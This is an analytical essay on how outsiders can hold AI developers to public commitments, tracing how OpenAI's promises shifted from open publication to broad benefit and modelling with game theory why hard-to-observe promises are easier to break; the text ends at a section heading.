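# Holding AI developers to commitments that outsiders cannot easily check

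## What it takes to hold a company to a promise

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often make public commitments about how they will act or what their work will achieve. A commitment to publish research is relatively easy to check from outside the company, while a commitment that the work will benefit all of humanity gives outsiders almost nothing to check. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made commitments of both kinds.

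Frontier developers are the companies that matter most for this subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of such companies, uses the term for those that build frontier AI systems, either by training models from scratch or by significantly extending what existing models can do. Several of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. An outsider is anyone without access to a developer's internal records, which includes the public, journalists, independent researchers, customers and most regulators.

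An outsider could judge largely from a list of a developer's papers whether it had broken the promise to publish. Anyone can notice if the company stops publishing papers while it keeps releasing products. But the promise does not specify how much of its research the company must publish, how soon, or whether it must include computer code, and nobody outside can count the results it leaves unpublished. A more exact promise would close most of these gaps.

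The promise of benefit is harder to make checkable. Suppose a developer's product makes medical advice cheaper for millions of people and puts many translators out of work. To judge whether the company kept its word, an outsider would need more than a list of documents. They would have to decide whose gains count, whether those gains offset other people's losses, how many years to include, and what would have happened if the company had never existed.

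### Four steps from a promise to a consequence

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an explanation. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but the definition covers organisations in general.

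Bovens's definition also excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to scrutinise it. Nor is a statement to the world at large, or an account that the actor is free to withhold. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The consequences need not be legal, and can include a ruined reputation or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

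Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, argue that information and sanctions are necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because both presuppose some agreement about how to judge the use of power and who has the right to judge it. Together, the two accounts suggest that outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if there is a criterion fixed in advance, evidence that reaches outsiders, a judge other than the company, and a consequence for breaking it.

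The economist Oliver Hart gives an example of a missing criterion in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the revised text of his Nobel lecture. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the parties cannot predict which will matter. Ten years later the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce and more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Hart argues that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. By the same reasoning, a developer that promises only to benefit humanity keeps the right to decide what the promise requires, because it owns the models.

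*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers an example of a usable criterion. It asks developers to say who has the power to halt an AI system, and accepts only answers that contain a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that has either worked in practice or passed a test under independent observation. If neither has happened, the developer may say so instead. The list was designed for questions of control, but a name, a date and a number would make most other pledges more precise too.

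AI pledges are particularly weak when it comes to who judges whether they have been kept. The forums Bovens lists include courts, auditors, professional bodies, and interest groups and other members of the public. Courts provide the least ambiguous form of accountability because they apply detailed legal standards. He notes that interest groups and public panels often lack the power to judge or to sanction. A pledge addressed to everyone tends to be left to this last group. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

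A forum willing to judge a company still needs to know whom to question. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that outsiders cannot tell who answers for it. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) examined the websites of four chatbot developers, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that none stated who among its staff, managers or board was accountable for responsible AI. Outsiders can still hold the company as a whole to account, as courts commonly do, but they first have to find a forum that can summon it.

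In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied a version of Bovens's test to six arrangements and rated the voluntary commitments of frontier AI laboratories "failing" on accountability, because the laboratories choose what to disclose, they need not justify themselves before any forum, and no outside body can penalise them. US medical device regulation received the top rating. The regulator reviews evidence before a device reaches the market, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can order a recall. Nuclear material inspection also scored well, since inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes.

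These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and their standard is an independent forum with a record of enforcement. Bovens's own definition is a little less strict, because it allows a journalist to act as a forum and bad publicity to count as a consequence. By that definition, the main thing missing is an obligation to answer, since a developer can choose not to reply when a newspaper criticises it.

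### Observable and verifiable conduct

The people who care about a promise can have evidence about whether it was kept that is of no use to a judge. Economists who study contracts therefore distinguish between observable and verifiable conduct. Conduct is observable if those people can see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to a third party, such as a court or an auditor, that can impose a consequence.

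Suppose a developer promises to cooperate in good faith with outside safety researchers. After six months, the researchers know whether it is doing so, because they have seen how long replies take and whether staff answer their questions or avoid them. But if they went to court, their evidence would be polite emails, with a plausible reason for every delay. The conduct is observable to the researchers but not verifiable by a court. They can still end the arrangement or warn their colleagues, but they cannot easily get anyone else to act on what they know.

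Other conduct is neither observable nor verifiable. For example, a developer might promise that its executives will give serious weight to safety warnings before they release a model. Outsiders cannot observe the executives' discussions. A court could obtain the minutes and learn how long the executives discussed a warning, but it still would not know whether the discussion could have changed anyone's mind.

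A third possibility, which matters a great deal for AI, is that conduct is hidden but could be verified if the company let someone in. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer ran a particular test before a release, for example, but an auditor with access to the test logs could find out in an afternoon. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for third parties to check developers' safety claims using deep and secure access to non-public information.

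When money is at stake, people often base their agreements on what they can verify. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on contracts between start-ups and venture capital investors. These contracts often tie control to financial measures, so that an investor may, for example, take over the board if earnings fall below an agreed level. Investors presumably care about more than earnings, such as whether the founder has sound judgement, but earnings are easier for a court to check. When conduct is hard even to observe, the promiser also has less reason to keep the promise, an effect that economists have modelled formally.

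### Promises about actions, results and procedures

Commitments also differ in what they require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts government rules by the stage of a firm's activity they target. A rule can require a firm to take certain actions, reach a certain outcome, or plan and manage itself in a certain way. Promises can be sorted the same way, and each kind tends to fail at a different step.

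Promises about actions, such as publishing research or giving a government institute access to a model before release, usually come with the best evidence. The criterion is fairly clear, and somebody outside the company can see whether the act took place. But there is often no consequence for breaking the promise. If a developer stops publishing, outsiders can complain, but a voluntary pledge to the public seldom gives them a right to demand the papers. Some actions also happen in private, which leaves outsiders without evidence.

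The first difficulty with a promise about results is measuring them. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a rule about outcomes works only if the government can measure the outcome, or something closely correlated with it, at a tolerable cost. A regulator can easily use what goes into a plant to calculate how much carbon dioxide it emits, without a detector on every chimney, but no comparable calculation exists for how much a company benefits humanity.

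Several of the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 illustrate the difficulty of holding a company to a promise. For example, the companies agreed to support the development of AI that can help with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. To grade them on this pledge, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to add its own distinction between supporting research that serves social goals and selling commercial services to organisations that pursue them. The distinction seems sensible, but it came two years after the promise, and a company that disputed it could fairly say that it had never agreed to it.

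Promises about procedures cover which risks a company assesses, who reviews the assessment, and what happens when the reviewer objects. Safety frameworks consist largely of such promises, and the White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" is another. Evidence is the step that tends to fail, because outsiders cannot see whether the company follows its procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the published documents, cautions that they may not match what companies do. A company that promises little on paper may have stronger internal governance than one that promises a lot.

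Two schemes that Coglianese and Lazer describe show how important it is to let someone outside a company see its records. Under United States food safety rules, a meat processor must identify the hazards at each stage of production, set its own limit at every point where it can control them, and keep extensive records. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to plan how to use less of them, and a planner authorised by the state had to certify each plan. But the law did not oblige firms to follow their plans, and it kept the plans from the public as proprietary information, so a resident living near a plant could learn little more than that a certified plan existed.

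Coglianese and Lazer stress that people disagree about what counts as good management, so even an inspector with full access to a firm's documents may struggle to say that it planned badly. They still find the case for rules about procedures strongest where outcomes are hard to measure and where firms differ from one another or change their technology quickly. Frontier AI appears to meet both conditions, which may partly explain why so many safety commitments concern procedures.

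### Why "benefit" and "public interest" have no agreed test

The promise of benefit lacks a criterion. The closest established idea is the public interest, which lawyers and political theorists have long debated without agreeing on a definition. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that the term appears in both government policy and the mission statements of leading AI companies, and that this apparent consensus hides disagreement about what the public interest requires. Nearly everyone accepts that it goes beyond private interests, but opposing sides of a dispute can still both appeal to it, such as people who want a chatbot to refuse more requests and people who want it to refuse fewer.

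Majority opinion does not settle what is in the public interest. Cohen and Suzor give the example of freedom from harassment, an interest that everyone shares. A specific threat to it may fall mainly on a small group, and the majority who never face the threat may not recognise it. Most people polled would then say they are content, even though a shared interest is under threat.

Many theorists have responded by giving up on a general definition of the public interest. According to *Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI projects, they hold that people must work out the public interest separately for each issue, using both substantive values and fair procedure. This makes the idea more workable, but it replaces the problem of defining the public interest with the problem of deciding who runs the process. AI companies have tried running it themselves. Anthropic, for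 instance, recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot Claude. Cohen and Suzor see some value in such exercises, but they note that the company typically decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

Who should judge whether a company has kept its promise depends on which view of accountability we accept. Grant and Keohane describe two, in which the right to judge belongs either to the people a decision affects or to those who entrusted the decision-maker with power. In a democracy these groups overlap heavily, since voters both choose a government and live under it. The overlap is much smaller for a company that promises to benefit all of humanity. Everyone alive is affected, but the company got its money and its mandate from its investors and directors. They can question and replace its executives, and they may be satisfied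 with its conduct when many of the people it promised to benefit are not.

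## How OpenAI's pledges moved from publication to benefit

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of "humanity as a whole". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Broad benefit was therefore OpenAI's aim from the start, but over the next decade it withdrew or loosened most of the more specific promises that accompanied that aim.

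### The founding promises

Outsiders could check much of the 2015 announcement by counting papers, downloading code and searching patent registers. They could not easily check whether researchers were "strongly encouraged" to publish, because encouragement happens inside a company and a researcher who never publishes may still have been encouraged to.

OpenAI made similar promises in legal documents, some weaker and some stronger. Its certificate of incorporation, which it later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, commits it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and OpenAI decides when that is. The firmest version is in its 2016 application for tax exemption to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. OpenAI gave the application to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as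 *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In the application, OpenAI wrote that it would "regularly release its research results on its website" and share its software under open-source licences, and that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products.

OpenAI's promise to the IRS was closer to being enforceable by outsiders than its announcement was. OpenAI told the IRS what it would release and where, and the IRS can withdraw a tax exemption. But the promise was not permanent. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises non-profits, told the Associated Press that an organisation whose plans change must report this on its annual tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

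On an early version of its website, from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI also promised to "not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected eventually to keep some technologies private for safety reasons. This promise is hard to check because it is about motives, and an outsider who notices that a company has withheld a result usually cannot tell why.

### What "open" meant to the founders

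On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, then its co-chair, about an essay that questioned whether AI should be open. Sutskever summarised its argument that if AI at some point improves extremely fast, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would let an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. The thread is on Internal Tech Emails, a site that reproduces technology companies' correspondence.

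Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

The public learned of this exchange eight years later, when OpenAI (2024) quoted it in response to a lawsuit by Musk. The main text of OpenAI's post left out the end of the quotation. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes the missing words, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

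The email shows that some of OpenAI's founders saw publishing as a means that they would later give up. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of the promise to publish could not have known this. The email does not show that the early promises were insincere, since its advice was to publish for the time being, and OpenAI did publish a lot.

### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI said in its Charter, a statement of principles released in April 2018, that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This was candid and gave fair warning to anyone who joined or funded OpenAI afterwards. But it also made publication a weaker criterion for judging OpenAI, because a fall in output would no longer show that the company had broken its word.

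The Charter's first principle commits OpenAI to using any influence it obtains over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. The person owed the duty can normally sue if the other party neglects it, but humanity cannot sue OpenAI.

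Before the Charter, outsiders could compare OpenAI's output with its promise to publish. Afterwards, they could still look for papers on safety and policy, but much of the central promise, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, would not apply until AGI existed.

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and open weights

OpenAI first withheld a major language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the largest version to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published bigger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. For nine months, most outsiders could not reproduce the largest model's results. But OpenAI had said what it was withholding and why, and it let four outside research organisations study the full model before releasing it.

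The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out far more, including the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training, how OpenAI had assembled the training data, and the training method. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be*, Sutskever attributed the omissions to fears about competition and safety.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with the early promise not to keep information private for private benefit. A defender could reply that OpenAI's commercial success pays for its mission, so the benefit is not really private. Outsiders can debate this only because Sutskever volunteered the motive. If he had mentioned only safety, they would have had little evidence of a commercial motive.

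OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 nevertheless listed the GPT-4 report as an example of "publishing widely-impactful research". A company can therefore easily keep a bare promise to publish by releasing a long document that omits what other researchers would need to repeat the work.

OpenAI returned to partial openness in August 2025 when it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the models on their own machines, so outsiders can test them without asking OpenAI. However, OpenAI did not release the training data, and tests of these two models reveal little about the stronger models it keeps on its own servers.

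### Dating a breach

Critics who believe that OpenAI broke its promise to publish might point to 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld most of it, or to 14 March 2023, when it released GPT-4 with little technical detail. A defender could answer that OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2, or that "strongly encouraged" never covered every model. The two sides would disagree about how to read the promise, but both would be arguing from public documents.

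There is no comparable day for the promise of broad benefit. Suppose a critic says that OpenAI broke that promise by keeping its best models for paying customers. OpenAI could reply that AGI does not exist yet, that hundreds of millions of people use its free version, or that today's revenue will pay for tomorrow's benefits. The critic cannot refute any of these replies with a document, and OpenAI could repeat the last one every year.

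When OpenAI defended its record in 2024, it gave examples of how its tools were helping people. Albania was using them to speed up its accession to the European Union by as much as 5.5 years, a healthcare provider in Rhode Island had simplified its surgical consent forms, and Iceland was using GPT-4 to help preserve its language. A journalist could check each of these examples, but the list includes no harms and no standard for judging whether the benefits were too few or too narrow. A company could probably compile a similar list in a year when it had done more harm than good.

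### The mission statement in the tax filings

American non-profits must describe their mission each year on Form 990, a public tax return. Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's wording for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. He notes that the statement has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax year | Change to the mission statement |
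|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to help the world build safe AI, and to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018 | It drops the words about sharing plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself, rather than help the world build it |
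| 2022 | It adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | It cuts the statement to one sentence, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Outsiders learned of these changes late. According to Civic Intelligence, a site that catalogues such filings, OpenAI signed its 2018 tax return on 15 November 2019. It signed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the non-profit changed its name to the OpenAI Foundation as part of a restructuring.

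The loss of "safely" drew the most attention. The word had appeared only in the statements for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mentioned safe AI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly wrote that it had been in every previous filing. The 2024 return still uses "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's activities.

Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits, argues in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. This is a fair point, since a regulator or critic could at least have quoted the word "safely" in the old mission back at the company. But "safely" never came with a test, and the new mission statement closely follows the one in the 2018 Charter, which covers safety in a separate section. Outsiders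 arguably lost more in 2018, when OpenAI removed the words about openly sharing its plans and capabilities, because they could check whether it had published plans.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. OpenAI could explain almost any future change the same way, because nobody can test whether the new words serve the goal better than the old ones.

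Even the wording of the founding announcement has changed. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In the copy on OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible".

### Documents on request

Organisations also state on Form 990 whether they show the public their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements, though the law does not require them to make these public. OpenAI answered "Documents available upon request" in its *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for 2018, and gave the same answer for 2021.

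In *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, Dave (2024) reported in Wired that January that OpenAI had turned down the magazine's request for its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy. A spokesperson said that since 2022 the company had followed industry practice and did not distribute additional internal documents. In its return for 2023, which it signed ten months after the article, OpenAI answered: "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

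After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, outsiders wanted to know who could appoint and remove the board's members. In California's charity registry, they could find bylaws that OpenAI submitted in 2017, which provide that the directors elect and remove one another, but they could not tell whether those rules still applied.

This promise was modest, but anyone could test it by sending a letter, and OpenAI failed that test on a particular day. It still met a legal duty to disclose later in 2024, when it gave the Associated Press its 2016 tax application, which non-profits must make available.

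### The promise to stop and assist

The Charter's most unusual commitment is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but said that a typical trigger might be that the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

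The whole industry would notice if OpenAI stopped competing, but it is difficult to establish that OpenAI should have stopped when it has not. Outsiders can read a rival's safety framework and form a view of its values, but the Charter contains no criteria for "value-aligned" and leaves the verdict to OpenAI. It also does not name anyone to estimate the rival's chance of success. Judging whether a rival will get there "before we do" would require comparing its progress with that of OpenAI's unreleased models, which only OpenAI can examine.

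Suppose every independent forecaster gave a rival a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could answer that its estimate was 40 per cent, that the rival cared too little about safety, or that OpenAI's models were further ahead. It could also fail to agree on terms with the rival. It could even choose a different trigger, since the two-year condition is only what a trigger "might be". An outsider could suspect bad faith in any of these cases but could not prove it.

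The clause attracted attention again in 2026 because Altman published a new set of principles that April that left it out, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026). OpenAI had also begun to put less emphasis on AGI, which the clause's trigger depends on. Altman had written on a personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. That could be a reason to drop the clause, since helping a single leading project might well give one company control of AGI.

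But the Charter, still containing the clause, remained on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so outsiders could not be sure whether the promise was in force, let alone whether its conditions had been met.

### The case for publishing less, and the reply

The risk of misuse is a serious argument against publishing everything. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the parameters, and it cannot recall a published method. A firm promise in 2015 to publish everything would have been easy to check, but it might later have forced OpenAI to choose between breaking its word and releasing something dangerous.

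Publication can also speed up a race between developers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) finds the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial, because it spreads useful technology. The later effects worry him more, because the leader's advantage shrinks if every developer can read its science and source code. A developer that is only two weeks ahead can't spend six months on safety tests without losing its lead, as one that is two years ahead could.

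Another argument is that products do more good than papers. A research paper mainly helps people with the training and hardware to use it, while a free chatbot helps anyone with a phone. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the company sees products that help people solve problems as the best way to accomplish its mission.

These arguments justify keeping some things from the public, but critics reply that they do not justify keeping those things from everyone. OpenAI itself made this distinction in 2019, when it let outside researchers study the full GPT-2 before releasing it to the public. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It did not name the third parties or set a date.

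Bostrom's analysis partly supports the critics, because he treats openness as several separate choices. He thinks openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten a race, but that openness about goals and safety measures is plausibly good in both the short and long term. A developer that accepted his argument would publish less about how to build its models and more about how it keeps them safe.

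The critics' reply is stronger for some kinds of disclosure than for others. A rival can learn from test results which capabilities are within reach, and every auditor with access to a model could leak it. But nobody can build a weapon or a competing model from bylaws or conflict-of-interest policies, so neither misuse nor racing explains why OpenAI stopped sharing them.

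## Why a promise that is hard to observe is easier to break

Critics can name days on which OpenAI arguably stopped keeping its promise to publish, but they cannot name one for its promise to benefit humanity. This difference affects how a company behaves as well as later arguments about its behavior, because breaking a promise is less risky when outsiders are unlikely to notice. A simple model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others do, gives a rough idea of how much the risk falls.

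### A model of trust and detection

Suppose outsiders trust a company to keep a promise. Their trust is worth b to the company per period, because it attracts customers and recruits and makes regulators more lenient. Keeping the promise costs c per period, in money spent or revenue forgone. A company that breaks the promise saves c and keeps receiving b until outsiders stop trusting it.

At the end of each period, outsiders decide whether the company kept its promise. The detection rate, p, is the chance that they conclude the company broke its promise when it did. The false-alarm rate, q, is the chance that they conclude the company broke its promise when it kept it. If they conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the company broke its promise, they stop trusting it for good, and it earns nothing more from their trust.

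Finally, the discount factor, δ, measures how much the company cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today.

A company that always keeps its promise earns b − c now and has a chance of 1 − q of still having outsiders' trust in the next period. If V is the total value of being trusted, then V = b − c + δ(1 − q)V, which rearranges to:

V = (b − c) / (1 − δ(1 − q))

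Now suppose that the company considers breaking its promise. It would save c, but its chance of losing outsiders' trust would rise from q to p. What it stands to lose is the future value of that trust, δV. It therefore keeps its word if:

c ≤ δ(p − q)V

V also depends on c, since trust is worth less to a company that pays a lot to deserve it. Substituting the formula for V gives the highest cost that the company will bear before it breaks the promise:

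c* = δ(p − q)b / (1 − δ + δp)

The table compares a promise to keep publishing with a promise to benefit humanity, when δ is 0.9 and b is 10. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured detection rates for promises like these. They reflect the assumption that outsiders would nearly always notice if a company stopped publishing and would seldom accuse it wrongly, but would do only slightly better than guessing when judging whether it benefits humanity.

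| | Open publication | Broad benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (p) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate (q) | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Highest bearable cost (c*) | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Value of always keeping the promise, if c = 3 | 64 | 25 |
| Value of always breaking it, if c = 3 | 10 | 27 |

The company would give up almost nine-tenths of the value of trust to keep publishing, but less than a quarter of it to keep the promise of benefit. If keeping each promise cost 3 per period, it would keep the first and break the second. If p and q were equal, c* would be zero, because outsiders would be just as likely to condemn the company whether or not it kept its word, so it would gain nothing by keeping it.

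In this model, eliminating false alarms raises c* slightly more than a large improvement in detection does. If outsiders became much better at catching breaches of the benefit promise, so that p rose from 0.30 to 0.95 while q stayed at 0.20, c* would rise to 7.1. If they instead still missed 70 per cent of breaches but never accused an honest company, c* would rise to 7.3. With no false alarms, an honest company can expect to be trusted for as long as it behaves well, so it has more to lose by breaking its promise.

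### Why harsher punishment is a poor cure

When detection is unlikely, an obvious response is to raise the penalty. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as well as a certain $100 fine, at least for people who do not mind risk. But this works well only if innocent people are rarely fined.

The company would break the promise of broad benefit, which costs 3 to keep. If it must also pay a fine of 21 when outsiders conclude that it broke its word, it has just enough reason to keep the promise. But an honest company then has a 20 per cent chance in each period of being fined for something it did not do. This costs it 4.2 per period on average, more than it spends on keeping the promise, and the value of being trusted falls from 25 to 10.

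If keeping the promise costs 5, the fine has to be 95. An honest company would then expect to pay 19 per period in undeserved fines, which is more than the 5 it has left after keeping its promise, so it would do better to promise nothing. In general, if keeping a promise costs more than b(1 − q/p), any fine large enough to make companies keep it would also deter honest companies from making it. With the numbers in the table, this limit is 9.9 for open publication and 3.3 for broad benefit. Companies might also respond by wording their promises more vaguely.

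Even a company that valued the distant future as highly as the present would face the same limit, and would give up no more than 3.3 to keep the promise of benefit. The limit is low because the evidence is poor, and neither larger fines nor longer time horizons can improve the evidence.

Milder punishment does not lower c* by much. If outsiders withdrew their trust after only half of their adverse verdicts, c* for broad benefit would fall from 2.4 to 1.9, while an honest company would keep their trust for an average of ten periods instead of five.

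### Choosing which evidence should count

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström considers an employer who wants a worker to make an effort but sees only the result, which also depends on luck. Paying by results encourages effort, but it exposes the worker to risks they can't control. Holmström showed that another signal is worth adding to the contract if and only if it provides information about the worker's effort that the existing signals don't.

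A signal can help in judging a worker's effort even if the worker cannot influence it. A landowner who pays a farmer according to the harvest should also consider rainfall, because a poor harvest is stronger evidence of laziness in a wet year than in a drought. Similarly, a fall in translators' wages is weak evidence by itself that an AI developer has harmed them. It is more informative when compared with translators' wages in a country where the developer's product is not available.

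Noisy evidence can therefore still be useful. Suppose that two independent reviewers assess the promise of broad benefit, each with the detection and false-alarm rates in the table, and that outsiders stop trusting the company only if both reviewers find a breach. Outsiders would catch only 9 per cent of breaches, but would raise false alarms only 4 per cent of the time. The highest bearable cost would barely change, at 2.5, while an honest company would keep their trust for 25 periods on average instead of five. The ceiling on what fines could achieve would rise from 3.3 to 5.6. These gains depend on the second reviewer not copying the first.

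Two of Holmström's assumptions limit how far this helps with AI. He assumes the signals are good enough for a court to enforce a contract based on them, but few signals about benefit to humanity are that good. He also assumes the worker makes only one kind of effort, so the result does not cover a company that shifts its effort towards whatever outsiders measure.

### Can a commitment survive a small chance of error?

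In the detection model, outsiders always act on an adverse verdict. But outsiders who were certain that a company keeps its promises would dismiss every adverse verdict as a false alarm, and the company could then break its promises safely. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that this kind of reasoning can destroy the value of a commitment even when observation is almost perfect.

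Bagwell studied games in which a leader commits to an action and a follower then responds. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) sets out the payoffs below, which come from Bagwell's example. For example, the leader could be a firm that builds a large or a modest plant, and the follower a rival that then holds back or expands. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival holds back | Rival expands |
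|---|---|---|
| Leader builds a large plant | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader builds a modest plant | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The large plant costs the leader 1 whatever the rival does, and the leader gains 2 if the rival holds back. If neither firm could see the other's choice, the leader would build the modest plant, the rival would expand, and both would get 4. If the rival can see the plant, it holds back when the plant is large, because it gets 2 rather than 1, and expands when the plant is modest, because it gets 4 rather than 3. The leader therefore builds the large plant and gets 5 instead of 4, so a visible commitment is worth 1 to it.

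Now suppose that the rival relies on a report about the plant that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the rival is sure that the leader has built the large plant, it will treat a report of a modest one as a mistake and hold back anyway. But then the leader would do better to build the modest plant and get 6, so the rival had no good reason to be sure. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In the only equilibrium where both firms make definite choices, the leader builds the modest plant and the rival expands regardless of the report. Both firms get 4, the same as if the rival could not see the plant at all.

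An AI developer's admirers could fall into the same trap. If they are certain that the developer is careful, they will explain away any evidence of carelessness, and the developer won't need to be careful to keep their good opinion.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on pure strategies, in which firms do not randomise. If they may randomise, the game always has another equilibrium, whose result is close to that under perfect observation when errors are rare. When reports are 99 per cent accurate, the leader in this equilibrium builds the large plant 99 per cent of the time. The rival holds back after every report of a large plant and after about half the reports of a modest one. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost the full 5, because the small chance that it has built the modest plant gives the rival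 a reason to heed the reports.

With 90 per cent accuracy, the leader would still get about 4.9, but Turocy calculates that this equilibrium requires reports at least 75 per cent accurate. The threshold follows the same logic as the detection model. At 75 per cent accuracy, the rival hears that the plant is modest 75 per cent of the time when it is and 25 per cent when it is not. The gap of 0.5, multiplied by the 2 that the rival's restraint is worth to the leader, just offsets the 1 that the leader gives up by keeping the plant modest.

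Economists disagree about which equilibrium real players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a selection theory that picks the equilibrium with commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, point out that common selection methods favour the equilibrium without commitment, because each side would lose by departing from it. In the equilibrium with commitment, players randomise and are indifferent between their options.

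Adolph and Wolfstetter also extend Bagwell's result to reputation. They consider a monopolist with shops in a series of towns that wants to scare off competitors by committing in advance to price wars. Potential competitors think there is a small chance that the monopolist can make such a commitment, and they observe its plan with a small chance of error. In the equilibrium, a competitor enters in every town and the monopolist never fights. But the model rules out commitments to a random plan, and Adolph and Wolfstetter accept that allowing them might bring back equilibria in which commitment has value.

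### Why doubt makes commitments valuable

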